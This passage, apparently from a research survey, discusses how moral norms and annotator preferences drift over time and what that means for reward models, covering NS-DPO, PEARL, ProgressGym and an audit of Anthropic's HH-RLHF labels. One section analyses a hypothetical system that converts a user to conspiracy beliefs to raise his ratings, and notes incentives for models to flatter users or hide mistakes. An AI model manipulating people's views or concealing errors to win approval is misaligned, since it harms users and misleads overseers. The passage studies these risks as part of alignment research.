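Keswani and colleagues next trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. They trained two small neural networks for each person, one of which used the Bradley–Terry formula, and tested both on a fifth of that person's answers. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. The individual networks' error rates were about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

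Part of this gap would exist even if the models had learned everyone's values perfectly, because the test answers are inconsistent too. Suppose one person gives their usual answer 95% of the time and another 80%. A model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong on 5% of the first person's choices and 20% of the second's, a gap of 15 points.

Errors that grow with time would be better evidence of changing preferences. Keswani and colleagues trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones. In the least stable group, errors rose significantly after training on the first, third or fourth session, but the rise after training on the second fell just short of significance. The rise was small, and according to the paper's regression, each doubling of the number of choices since training added between about 0.2 and 1.6 percentage points. After training on the second session,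 errors rose faster in the most stable group than in the least stable.

### Relabelling the same hate speech

Annotators of hate speech are no more consistent. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had people label the same texts again later. They also tested whether switching between English and German made labels less stable, since people can judge moral questions differently in a second language, but found no such effect.

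The annotators repeated their first label 74.5% of the time on average. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the same rate, 74.2%, when 16 American crowd workers repeated four different tasks after a similar interval of two weeks. The rate was 74.4% for offensive language and 72.6% for a task on logical relations between sentences, so moral content may not be what makes labels unstable. The samples were small, though. The researchers had also chosen texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so labels in a typical dataset should be more stable.

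The crowd workers agreed with themselves only a little more than with each other. When labeling offensive language, two different people gave the same label 68.3% of the time. A team that re-collects labels usually has to recruit new people, so on similar texts it can expect about 32% of individual labels to differ from the old ones, even if it collects both sets on the same day.

### The 18.6% result

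Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before training on them. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of using a reward model to train a chatbot.) They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

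The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, whose verdicts are easy to reverse, so an ordinary set would probably show fewer reversals.

Each person rated each prompt only once, so the 18.6% does not measure retest disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A person with a ratio near 1 counts as inconsistent. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. Someone who sensibly rates a question about preventing shoplifting at 5 and a request for shoplifting tips at 80 gets a higher ratio than someone who rates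 both at 80.

The percentage is also doubtful. In simulations with panels of five, Ghafouri and colleagues found that 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when they drew only on the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 changed when they drew only on the less consistent half. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both simulations. If so, removing the less consistent annotators changed about one verdict in nine, rather than nearly one in five.

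Even the lower figure matters when comparing labels across years. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so a team that began filtering annotators this way would find more prompts harmful than before, even if norms hadn't changed. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

Ghafouri and colleagues found people who had rated the same exchange more than once in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. In 25, they judged that the annotator had no real preference to express. In 14 others, they thought the annotator had formed a view on the spot, as when someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether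 Kanye West is a good role model. Because they picked these cases for their inconsistency, the counts do not show how common either problem is.

### What a short retest can establish

Retesting people after a short interval measures how often answers change when norms are unlikely to have shifted. If a quarter of answers change within two weeks, and a team relabels a dataset after five years and also finds a quarter changed, it has no evidence of norm drift. Any estimate of drift has to account for the retest rate, because only change beyond that rate needs another explanation.

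The floor for majority labels differs from the floor for individual answers. Suppose five people label an item, and each has a 25% chance of answering differently two weeks later. A three-to-two verdict will reverse 38% of the time, and a unanimous one 10% of the time. The 10% figure is probably too high, since Boerstler and colleagues found that people rarely change their answers on items where everyone agrees.

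Two earlier studies that Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed found that people became less consistent as the time between answers grew, one over minutes to days and the other over one week to a month. Some people may remember their first answer for a while. The kidney study held its sessions two days apart and repeated questions within each session, so it could give too low a baseline for inconsistency in a comparison across years.

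Retests add little to the cost of a new project. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and preferably showing the two in separate sessions. But Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers reporting such repeats among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language technology research. For most old datasets, a team would have to run a retest today and assume that the original annotators were about as consistent as the new ones.

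A two-week retest cannot show how norms change over years. In Gallup's polls, American acceptance of gay or lesbian relations rose by 31 points between 2001 and 2022, an average of about 0.06 points every two weeks. A change that small would be undetectable among answers that vary by 20% or more. Fatigue and practice with the task could have caused the small decline in the kidney study, so it cannot be projected forward either. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change more over longer periods.

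A large change in norms, at least, should produce a different pattern from inconsistency. When people change their minds at random, about as many move from "acceptable" to "wrong" as the other way, so the changes largely cancel out. If a norm has changed, most of the changes go in one direction. Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that after an event such as #MeToo, annotators might agree well with each other at each date but disagree with their own earlier labels. They have not tested this over years. Their attempt to explain inconsistency over two weeks failed because two experts could hardly agree on which texts were ambiguous and which were matters of opinion.

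### The earlier preference, the later one or neither

Keswani and colleagues ask which preference an AI system should follow when someone's answers change. The case for following the later preference is that people often work out what they value by making choices. Someone who begins by weighing eight facts may realise after a hundred decisions that years of life gained matter most. Their later answers then express a considered view, so training that gives recent answers more weight would suit them.

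But people also simplify when they are tired. A participant in the fourth session may look only at years of life gained because reading the other facts takes effort. In that case the earlier answers are better, because the participant considered all the information before giving them. Both kinds of participant can make the same choices, so the order of their answers doesn't show which explanation is right.

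For other people, neither set of answers deserves priority. If their preferences have not formed yet, Keswani and colleagues would show them more cases and wait. If the changes are random, a method designed for noisy data can use all the answers together. A person may also be indifferent between two patients and choose differently on different days without having changed their mind. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients, so a hospital's system needs to recognise such ties and not treat one day's choice as a firm preference.

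Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons. This would help, but the reasons people give may not match their choices. Participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them. These ratings matched the choices least among people with stable answers, who said that more facts mattered than they seemed to use. A more direct check is to point out people's inconsistencies to them, which the researchers suggest for those who weigh many facts. Someone who sees both answers side by side can say which one they stand by, or that they can't decide.

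Pooling one person's answers from a few days is a reasonable default, since their order carried so little information in the kidney study. The choice is harder for a reward model with labels from 2019 and 2026. Tiredness in one session can't explain a shift that lasts for years, which strengthens the case for the later labels. But the two sets usually come from different people, so the developer can't ask anyone which answer they stand by and has to decide whose judgement the model should follow.

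## NS-DPO and ProgressGym: training on dated preferences

A developer with labels from 2019 and 2026 can train on both sets and give each label less weight as it ages. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), which first appeared in 2024. NS-DPO changes one term in direct preference optimisation, which many developers already use, but it needs the date of every label, which many datasets don't record.

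### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model:

1. Make a frozen copy of the language model, to serve as the reference.
2. For each response in a pair, divide its probability under the model in training by its probability under the reference.
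3. Take the logarithm of that ratio, multiply it by a constant τ, and treat the result as the response's reward.
4. Put the two rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjust the model so that the recorded choice becomes more probable.

When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so both rewards are 0 and the formula gives the chosen response a 50% probability. Suppose training makes the chosen response 1,000 times likelier than it is under the reference, and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely. With τ at 0.1, the value Son and colleagues used for language models, the rewards become 0.69 and −0.69 and the probability rises to 80%. A factor of 1,000 is not extreme for a whole response, because raising the probability of each word in a 300-word response by 2.3% is enough to produce it.

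DPO ignores dates, just as an ordinary reward model does. In the earlier example, where 80% of people preferred response A in 2019 and 30% in 2026, it would also fit a 55% preference for A.

### Giving old labels less weight

Son and colleagues start from the dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which a response's reward can change over time:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A, t) − r(B, t))))

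This formula can describe 80% in 2019 and 30% in 2026 without averaging them. But a dataset seldom has enough labels from each date to fit a separate set of rewards. NS-DPO therefore fits only the present rewards and treats an older label as weaker evidence about them. Training reduces a total called the loss, to which each label contributes

γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log P(recorded choice))

Here T is the present time step, t is the step at which the person made the choice, and P comes from the present rewards. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. As it approaches 1, the labels' weights become more equal and the method approaches ordinary DPO.

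Son and colleagues set γ to 0.95 in two of their three language-model experiments, where the labels came from steps 1 to 100 and the present was step 101.

| Time step of the label | Weight | Labels needed to equal one new label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 160 |

With a γ of 0.95, a label's weight halves every 13.5 steps. If every step has the same number of labels, all 100 steps together have about as much weight as 20 steps at full weight. The newest 20 steps account for 65% of the total and the oldest 50 for 7%. A step can be any length, so the same γ can discount old labels quickly or slowly in calendar time. If a step is a month, a label loses half its weight in a little over a year, and if it is a week, in about three months.

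With yearly steps and a γ of 0.8, the labels from 2019 would have a weight of 0.21 relative to those from 2026. The fitted preference for A would then be 39%, compared with 55% under ordinary DPO and 30% among people asked in 2026. Discounting moves the model towards present opinion, but the old labels still keep its preference for A too high.

### The regret bound and the drift budget

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how far NS-DPO can fall short. Regret is the average reward that the best model for present preferences would earn, minus the average reward that the trained model earns. Apart from constants and logarithms, and with high probability, regret is at most

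d × √B / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of labels, d is the number of parameters that describe people's preferences, and B is the drift budget. At each time step, some setting of the d parameters fits people's preferences best. The drift budget is an upper limit on the total distance this best setting travels over the whole period. Movement in both directions counts, so the 31-point rise and later 9-point fall in Gallup's polls on gay or lesbian relations would add up to 40 points.

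The proof also gives γ as 1 − √(B/(dT)), so a larger budget means faster discounting. In Son and colleagues' simplest simulation, preferences have eight parameters and move a distance of about 3.1 over the 100 steps, which gives a γ of 0.94. The exact value hardly mattered there, since NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of choices correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

Halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels. Standard methods need only four times as many, provided preferences never change.

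A chatbot developer can't rely on this result as a guarantee. The proof covers only models that score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, and fine-tuning a chatbot changes the features too. It treats B as known, though there is no obvious way to measure it for a real dataset. It also requires a minimum number of labels at every step, so it doesn't cover a project that stopped collecting them for a year. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, the bound never approaches zero, however long the developer collects labels, because old labels keep becoming less useful. Regret is also an average over prompts, so a model can have low regret and still be wrong about every question on a rare subject.

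### Three kinds of simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama 2, a small open chatbot from 2023. They measured how often the trained model gave the higher implied reward to the response preferred under the present standard, so guessing would score 50%. They created all of the drift artificially by assigning each pair in existing datasets to one of 100 time steps and changing the labels according to the step.

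The NS-DPO experiment on gradual change used survey questions that people in different countries had answered. Labels in the first third of the steps followed American opinion, those in the last third followed German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion, and those in between followed a mixture. NS-DPO scored above 60% and ordinary DPO around 55%, although the paper's text reports a gap of nearly 10 points. The gap is largely due to how the two methods weight the labels. Ordinary DPO gives a third of the weight to the American labels and a third to the target country's, while NS-DPO gives 3% to the American labels and 82% to the target country's.

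Scores in the 60s are better than they look. Each label is a random draw, so if 40% of Germans choose one answer and 20% choose another, the label marks the more popular answer as preferred only two thirds of the time. If the test labels were drawn the same way, even a perfect model would get many of them wrong.

To simulate a sudden change in preferences, Son and colleagues labelled prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, with two existing reward models. They used PairRM for pairs before the change point and ArmoRM for pairs after it. ArmoRM's preferences were also the standard for the test.

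| Change point | New labels as a share of all labels | New labels' share of the weight in NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Step 51 | 50% | 93% |
| Step 66 | 35% | 84% |
| Step 81 | 20% | 65% |

NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by the most, up to 20 points, when the change came late and the two reward models disagreed about most of the pairs. In that situation ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences. When the reward models disagreed about 70% of the pairs or fewer, the two methods did about equally well. Real norms probably change on a far smaller share of pairs. If 6% of a dataset's labels were stale, as in a hypothetical case described earlier, this experiment gives little reason to expect NS-DPO to measurably raise the average score.

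The other experiment simulated a shift from helpfulness to safety, using prompts and responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset. Son and colleagues replaced the human labels with ArmoRM's helpfulness ratings before the change point and its safety ratings afterwards. NS-DPO again did better, especially when the change came late. But in the version with a sudden change, they calculated γ from the change point. For a change at step 80, their formula gives 0.77, which leaves under 1% of the weight to labels from before the change. A developer who knew the date of a change that precisely could simply delete the older labels. Son and colleagues compared NS-DPO with deletion only in their simplest simulation, where the best cut-off eventually performed as well but took more training steps.

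NS-DPO led by more than 10 points in a test meant to shift gradually from helpfulness to safety. But the printed formula for the shift seems to run backwards. It jumps to the safety ratings at step 33, moves gradually back to helpfulness, and jumps to safety again at step 66. The change was not gradual if the code used the same formula.

These experiments don't imitate norm drift very closely. The survey data replaces one group of people with another, the UltraFeedback test replaces one measuring tool with another, and the HH-RLHF test changes the question. NS-DPO uses only the date and the choice, so it treats these changes alike. The experiments show that it can follow a large, consistent change in labels, whatever the cause.

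### Putting the date in the prompt

A simpler way to use dates is to add the time step to each prompt, train with ordinary DPO, and ask the finished model for answers as of the present. Older preferences count as much as newer ones, and the model could in principle learn both the old standard and the new one. In the survey experiment, this did no better than leaving the dates out.

The present step, 101, never appeared in the training data, so the model had to infer that it should answer as it would at step 100 rather than step 1. A bare step number also gives a language model no information about the period. A larger model given real dates might do better, since its training text would include a good deal about how opinion in 2019 differed from opinion in 2026.

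### Old labels that are still right

NS-DPO assumes that all labels become less informative at the same rate as they age, but some norms change faster than others. Opinion about same-sex relations changed a lot in twenty years, while hardly anyone changed their mind about whether a babysitter may hit a child.

NS-DPO's discounting of old labels does the most harm to an unchanged norm when the norm concerns something rare. Suppose that at step 20 labellers compared 40 pairs about whether a doctor may reveal a patient's illness to an employer, and preferred the discreet answer every time. The subject next comes up at step 100, when one careless labeller prefers the indiscreet answer. Ordinary DPO weighs 40 labels against one. With a γ of 0.95, each old label has a weight of 0.017, so the 40 together count for about two thirds of a label, less than the careless one. A real model would also learn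 from related examples about privacy, which would soften the effect. But the most serious safety problems are often rare in the data, and NS-DPO weakens old evidence about them as much as it weakens old evidence about a norm that has reversed.

Son and colleagues report that NS-DPO does no harm when preferences haven't changed, based on a test in which it matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback without drift. That test had only 500 pairs, so a loss of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. A γ of 0.95 adds about as much random error as throwing away six of every ten labels. That much error may be acceptable with 10,000 pairs on common subjects, but not with 40 pairs on a rare one.

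Discounting also magnifies any other recent change. If a new contractor with younger staff supplied the last 20 of 100 steps, its labels would have 65% of the weight. A batch of inconsistent answers would also count for more if it were the latest, even though Keswani and colleagues found that people often change an answer for no lasting reason.

Collecting new labels can correct some of this. If a developer shows the doctor pairs to five new people and they all prefer the discreet answer, their labels have today's date and full weight, so they outweigh the careless label five to one. If the five people had disagreed with the old labels, the developer would have learned that too. So it makes sense to spend a relabelling budget first on subjects with old labels and few recent ones.

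### Forgetting only what has changed

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, object to uniform forgetting for a similar reason. Their example is a user who used to want short, formal answers and now wants long, formal ones. A system that discounts all its old evidence about this user has to relearn the preference for formality, even though that preference hasn't changed.

PEARL chooses which of several chatbot responses to show a user. It predicts the user's rating of each one, shows one, and then sees the rating for that one only. To decide when to try something new, it records how much evidence it has about each feature of a response. In the standard method this evidence can only accumulate, so the system grows ever more confident about a taste that the user may have lost. PEARL makes one further adjustment after a surprising rating, meaning one that missed the prediction by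 more than usual for that user:

new uncertainty = old uncertainty + η × (error)² × (direction of the response's features)

The constant η sets the size of the adjustment, and the uncertainty can never exceed the level it had before any data was collected. If a long, formal answer gets an unexpectedly high rating, PEARL's uncertainty rises for answers with that combination of features and stays low for the rest. The system then tries more such answers and retrains on the ratings.

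Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate the advantage of targeted forgetting for a model with 128 features, about five of which have changed. If the system was about equally sure of every feature, uniform forgetting has to add roughly 25 times as much total uncertainty to add the same amount to the changed features.

The measured advantage is smaller. They tested PEARL on PRISM, whose 1,500 participants rated answers from 21 language models, and reversed the ratings of half the users. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the chosen responses earned these averages:

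| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| PEARL without the extra adjustment | 0.616 |
| Always showing the response with the best predicted rating | 0.601 |
| Best method that looks only at a window of recent ratings | 0.560 |
| Choosing at random | 0.542 |
| A model that never updates | 0.541 |

When nobody's ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and always showing the predicted best scored 0.684, so PEARL's caution barely lowered its score. However, the figures in the table were measured after ten passes through the same interactions, and a real user asks each question only once. After a single pass, PEARL was not measurably ahead when half the users' ratings were reversed, and it was behind when a quarter were.

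The experiment also doesn't test the situation in the example. For each affected user, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy reversed the whole scale, so someone who had liked long, formal and accurate answers now disliked all three qualities. The test shows that PEARL can tell changed users from unchanged ones, but not that it can tell which of a single user's preferences have changed.

The evidence is even less direct for moral labels. PRISM's participants stated how much they cared about eight qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and values. Those who cared more about helpfulness were harder to predict after their ratings were reversed, as one would expect if that preference had guided their ratings. For values the relation was slightly negative, so the quality closest to morality did not seem to guide ratings in this way. PEARL also aims to follow a person's latest taste, while a developer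 may not want a safety rule to change to suit each user.

Most importantly, PEARL gets immediate feedback on its errors because the user rates the answer. A reward model trained on labels from 2019 gets no such signal unless someone collects new labels. With a new sample of labels, a developer could apply the same principle to each subject separately. Suppose people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, and a model trained on the old labels agrees with the new ones 79% of the time on privacy but 55% on sexuality. The developer could then discount the old labels on sexuality and keep those on privacy at full weight.

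### Nine centuries of preferences in ProgressGym

NS-DPO and PEARL are designed to adjust for a change that has already happened. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, ask whether an AI system could learn how moral views change and predict how they will change next. They worry that a chatbot trained on today's preferences will repeat today's moral mistakes to very many people and make those mistakes harder to correct.

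Nobody has preference labels from the thirteenth century, so Qiu and colleagues trained models to stand in for the people of each century. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, laws and letters, and sorted it by century. They then gave a small and a large version of Llama 3 extra training on each century's text, which produced 18 models covering nine centuries.

A questionnaire turns each model's views into 19 numbers. One question, for example, is whether a student who missed an assignment should accept the consequences or invent a family tragedy. The closeness of two models is the cosine similarity of their lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues set three tasks:

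- **Follow.** In each century, the system sees the preferences of that century's model and has to match them.
- **Predict.** The system sees the same preferences but has to come close to the views of later centuries.
- **Coevolve.** The simulated people learn from the AI system's answers as well as from the next century's model, and the score measures how close they come to the later course of history.

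They compared two strategies. One simply retrains on each century's preferences. The other projects the preferences forward and trains on the projection. If people rejected an answer in one century (−1) and preferred it in the next (+1), a straight line gives +3 for the century after, and the program enters that pair three times. A more elaborate version fits a curve to three centuries and looks two centuries ahead. The scores with DPO were:

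| Strategy | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current preferences | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Project along a straight line | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Project along a curve | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Retraining on current preferences was slightly better at predicting the future than either projection. The curve scored highest only on Coevolve, where retraining with a reward model instead of DPO came close, at 38.6. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and the differences are too small to support a general conclusion.

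The models are also doubtful stand-ins for people of past centuries, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they reflect historical values only to a limited extent. The models for all nine centuries gave nearly the same answers to basic moral questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that such views may have been stable throughout history, but the similarity could also come from the modern text on which Llama 3 was originally trained. When asked about God and the king, the large thirteenth-century model answered that "in many monarchies" people regard the king as God's appointee, which sounds like a modern encyclopedia. A recent language model had also cleaned the old texts and put them into modern English before training.

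If the centuries barely differ, a system can score high on Follow without tracking any change. The results table omits a model that never updated, so it's hard to tell how much of the 7.03 came from tracking change. Nearly all the texts are in English, and few people could write in the early centuries, so even perfect stand-ins would describe the views of a small part of humanity.

### Why a trend is not a justification

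Predict and Coevolve give higher scores for resembling later centuries, so in practice later views count as better. Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral because it makes no assumption about which direction counts as progress, but this scoring does make one, and that assumption needs an argument.

Some trends have led to terrible outcomes. Between 1600 and 1750 the Atlantic slave trade grew, and European colonies wrote slavery into their laws. A system trained on a straight-line projection from those years would have told people in 1750 that the future would favour the slaveholders. The case for abolition rested on what slavery did to the enslaved, and it would have been just as strong if the trend had never reversed.

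Projections can also be inaccurate. In Gallup's polls, acceptance of gay or lesbian relations rose by about 1.5 points a year between 2001 and 2022. Someone extending that trend in 2022 would have predicted 77% for 2026, but the actual figure was 62%. A developer who had trained a model on that forecast would have had to decide whether the model or the public was wrong, and could not have used the trend or the poll to decide.

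In ProgressGym's favour, present opinion doesn't justify a moral view any more than a trend does. A developer who trains on this year's labels also treats one date as special, and past majorities were wrong often enough that the present one is probably wrong about something. Qiu and colleagues concede that data alone may not be enough. Their method projects labels on a fixed set of pairs, so it can strengthen or weaken an existing view but can't introduce a new moral idea, and new ideas seem to have driven much of past progress. They suggest that AI systems might instead help people with moral reasoning. People could then examine the reasons for a view, which a projected trend doesn't supply.

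### Preferences that the AI has influenced

Coevolve is the only one of the three tasks in which the AI system affects the people it learns from. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this influence mathematically. In its model, a person's reward function can change between steps, partly because of the system's actions, so the same action can be good by the person's earlier standard and bad by the later one.

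In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. The sum of his ratings is positive from the third step, so converting him is the best strategy for a system that maximizes that sum. Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if he was already a believer when the developer recorded his preferences, the same rule would keep him a believer and draw him back in if he ever lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

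Periodic retraining may not help, because once the system has converted Bob, he will tell the labellers that he wants more conspiracy theories. His labels will be recent and honest, but they will reflect the system's influence on him. NS-DPO could make this worse because it gives the newest labels the most weight, and if AI systems gradually change people's views, those are the labels they have influenced most.

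Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts when a person changes.

| Judgement that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The person's view at the end | Ignores objections that the person had earlier |
| The person's view at the start | Can lock the person in, or make them miserable later |
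| The views the person would have held without the AI | Gives up on helping the person improve on them |
| The view at each moment, with a ban on changing how views develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| The view of the next step only | Makes the system less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| One view that the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every view the person could come to hold | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

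Ordinary training on human comparisons resembles the rule that counts people's final preferences, because people judge a response after reading it. This creates an incentive for a model to flatter them or hide its mistakes. Son and colleagues place NS-DPO between two other rules. NS-DPO treats present preferences as correct, but people will use the finished model later, when those preferences have become the initial ones.

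The examples are small and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. The mathematics also can't separate manipulation from education. If the system introduced Bob to opera, which he hated at first and then loved, the ratings could be identical and most people would approve. The ratings don't show whether the influence was legitimate, so someone has to judge that. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

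Klassen and colleagues suggest that a system could serve different people's values at different times, as five friends might take turns choosing a restaurant. One of their scoring rules treats each person at each date as a separate individual and multiplies everyone's satisfaction together, so a plan that leaves anyone with nothing at any date scores zero. This prevents the latest view from replacing the earlier ones. Taking turns suits restaurants better than moral labels, since a safety classifier that alternated between the standards of 2019 and those of 2026 would be unfair to everyone.

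Developers can't observe the views people would have held without AI, but they can compare labels from heavy and light chatbot users of the same age and country. If the two groups' labels move apart on a subject over several years, the newest labels may partly reflect the influence of earlier models. This evidence would be imperfect, because light users probably differ from heavy users in other ways. Developers would also have to record how much each labeller uses AI, along with the date of each label.

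## Anthropic's 2022 preference data: auditing and replacing old reward-model labels

HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset whose prompts the NS-DPO experiments reused with machine labels. Its original labels come from people who compared chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness (the "HH"). Researchers still train reward models on these labels but can't discount them by age, because the public files don't include label dates.

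### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Workers chatted with a language model, which offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which became the rejected one.

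Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The labels therefore record people's own intuitions, and are more exposed to norm drift than the Dynabench labels, whose annotators had to apply a written definition from 2012. The guidance also changed, because researchers discussed difficult cases with the workers as they came up and, partway through the project, sent a regular group extra suggestions, such as treating factual errors about vital matters as harmful.

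Most of the data came from American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Early on, about 20 workers produced around 80% of the data, and Anthropic later sent its priority tasks to a regular group of around 30. Of the 28 regulars who answered a survey, 19 were white and none was over 54. Moral views differ by age in Gallup's polls, so a different group of 30 Americans might have answered some moral questions differently, even in the same month.

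Each comparison has one worker's label. Anthropic dropped comparisons for which the worker reported the weakest preference, and it ignored the strength of preference in the rest, so the data doesn't show which decisions were close. When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only 63% of the time, though they suspected the sample was unrepresentative.

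### The missing dates

Anthropic describes each line as a pair of texts, one "chosen" and one "rejected". The helpfulness files are split by the kind of model that wrote the responses, which is the only clue to timing.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Early model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Early model, showing the responses that a reward model scored highest | 52,000 | 2,000 |
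| Models retrained about once a week | 22,000 | None |

The paper appeared in April 2022, so the labels are at least that old. The same repository has a separate, better-documented set of red-teaming transcripts. According to their datasheet, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the transcripts were collected from November 2021 to June 2022, and Anthropic hosts them but plans no updates. The datasheet doesn't cover the preference comparisons.

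### Current uses

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, HH-RLHF had more than 28,000 downloads a month and developers had trained more than 500 public reward models on it. AIKosh, the Indian government's dataset catalogue, also lists it. The AIKosh entry, *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, was last updated in August 2026 and has "NA" in its fields for coverage and updates.

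Much of the research that uses HH-RLHF doesn't depend on its moral content. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses 600 of its comparisons to test a method for training models for several users at once. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses it as one of several datasets to test a method for handling wrong labels. Stale labels do little damage in such experiments, since every method trains on the same ones, but they matter more when they are used to train a public reward model that someone then downloads to train a chatbot.

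Some developers now keep the prompts but get labels from other sources. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chatbot, considered HH-RLHF as a source of prompts for its last training stage. The rewards in that stage come from Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer open reward model, and the recipe uses no new human labels.

### Labels that were unreliable when new

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues published the first large outside audit of the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024). They read 4,200 of the responses that workers had chosen as less harmful and judged about 12% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the harm. Another 44% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a sensible answer, and the other 44% were harmful but better than the alternative. One author judged each response once, so the exact shares are uncertain.

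A comparison label becomes outdated only when the ranking of the two responses reverses. Suppose response A makes a mild joke about a disabled colleague and response B makes a cruel one. If people later stop tolerating the mild joke, A becomes unacceptable, but it is still less harmful than B, so the label stays the same. Auditors who ask only which response is worse will miss some norm drift, so they should also ask whether each response is acceptable.

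Other researchers have tried to repair the labels without collecting new judgements. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the original labels, then reversed the 25% of labels that conflicted with the model's predictions. A chatbot trained on the repaired labels beat its starting version in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, compared with 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset labelled by people and language models.

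Such repairs can make a dataset more consistent, but they can also shift it toward older norms. A reward model learns the most common standard in its data. If a tenth of the workers in 2022 already applied a norm that most people hold today, the model's predictions would conflict with their labels, and the repair would replace those labels with ones that reflect the older norm.

### Weekly updates that followed the model

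Anthropic refreshed its data during the project. A reward model becomes less reliable when the responses it scores are better than those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues therefore trained a chatbot, had workers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the existing ones, and trained a new reward model and a new chatbot on the combined data. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks.

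To check whether more data alone explained the gain, Anthropic trained two chatbots for helpfulness on equal numbers of comparisons. One set came entirely from the early model, and the other was an even mixture from all three stages. Workers preferred the chatbot trained on the mixture. Fresh comparisons clearly helped, but the experiment tested the effect of comparing better responses, and nobody relabeled the old pairs.

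The updates couldn't have tracked shifts in norms, because moral opinion barely changes in five weeks. The weekly rounds also added no harmlessness comparisons, and the older labels stayed in the training data.

People's expectations of chatbots may change much faster. When Bai and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison of models, the gaps between them had shrunk. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the text was generated, but also suggested that workers had become used to better responses. People relabeling the 2022 responses today might similarly reject some as clumsy, even if they seemed impressive at the time.

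### Newer preference data and RewardBench 2

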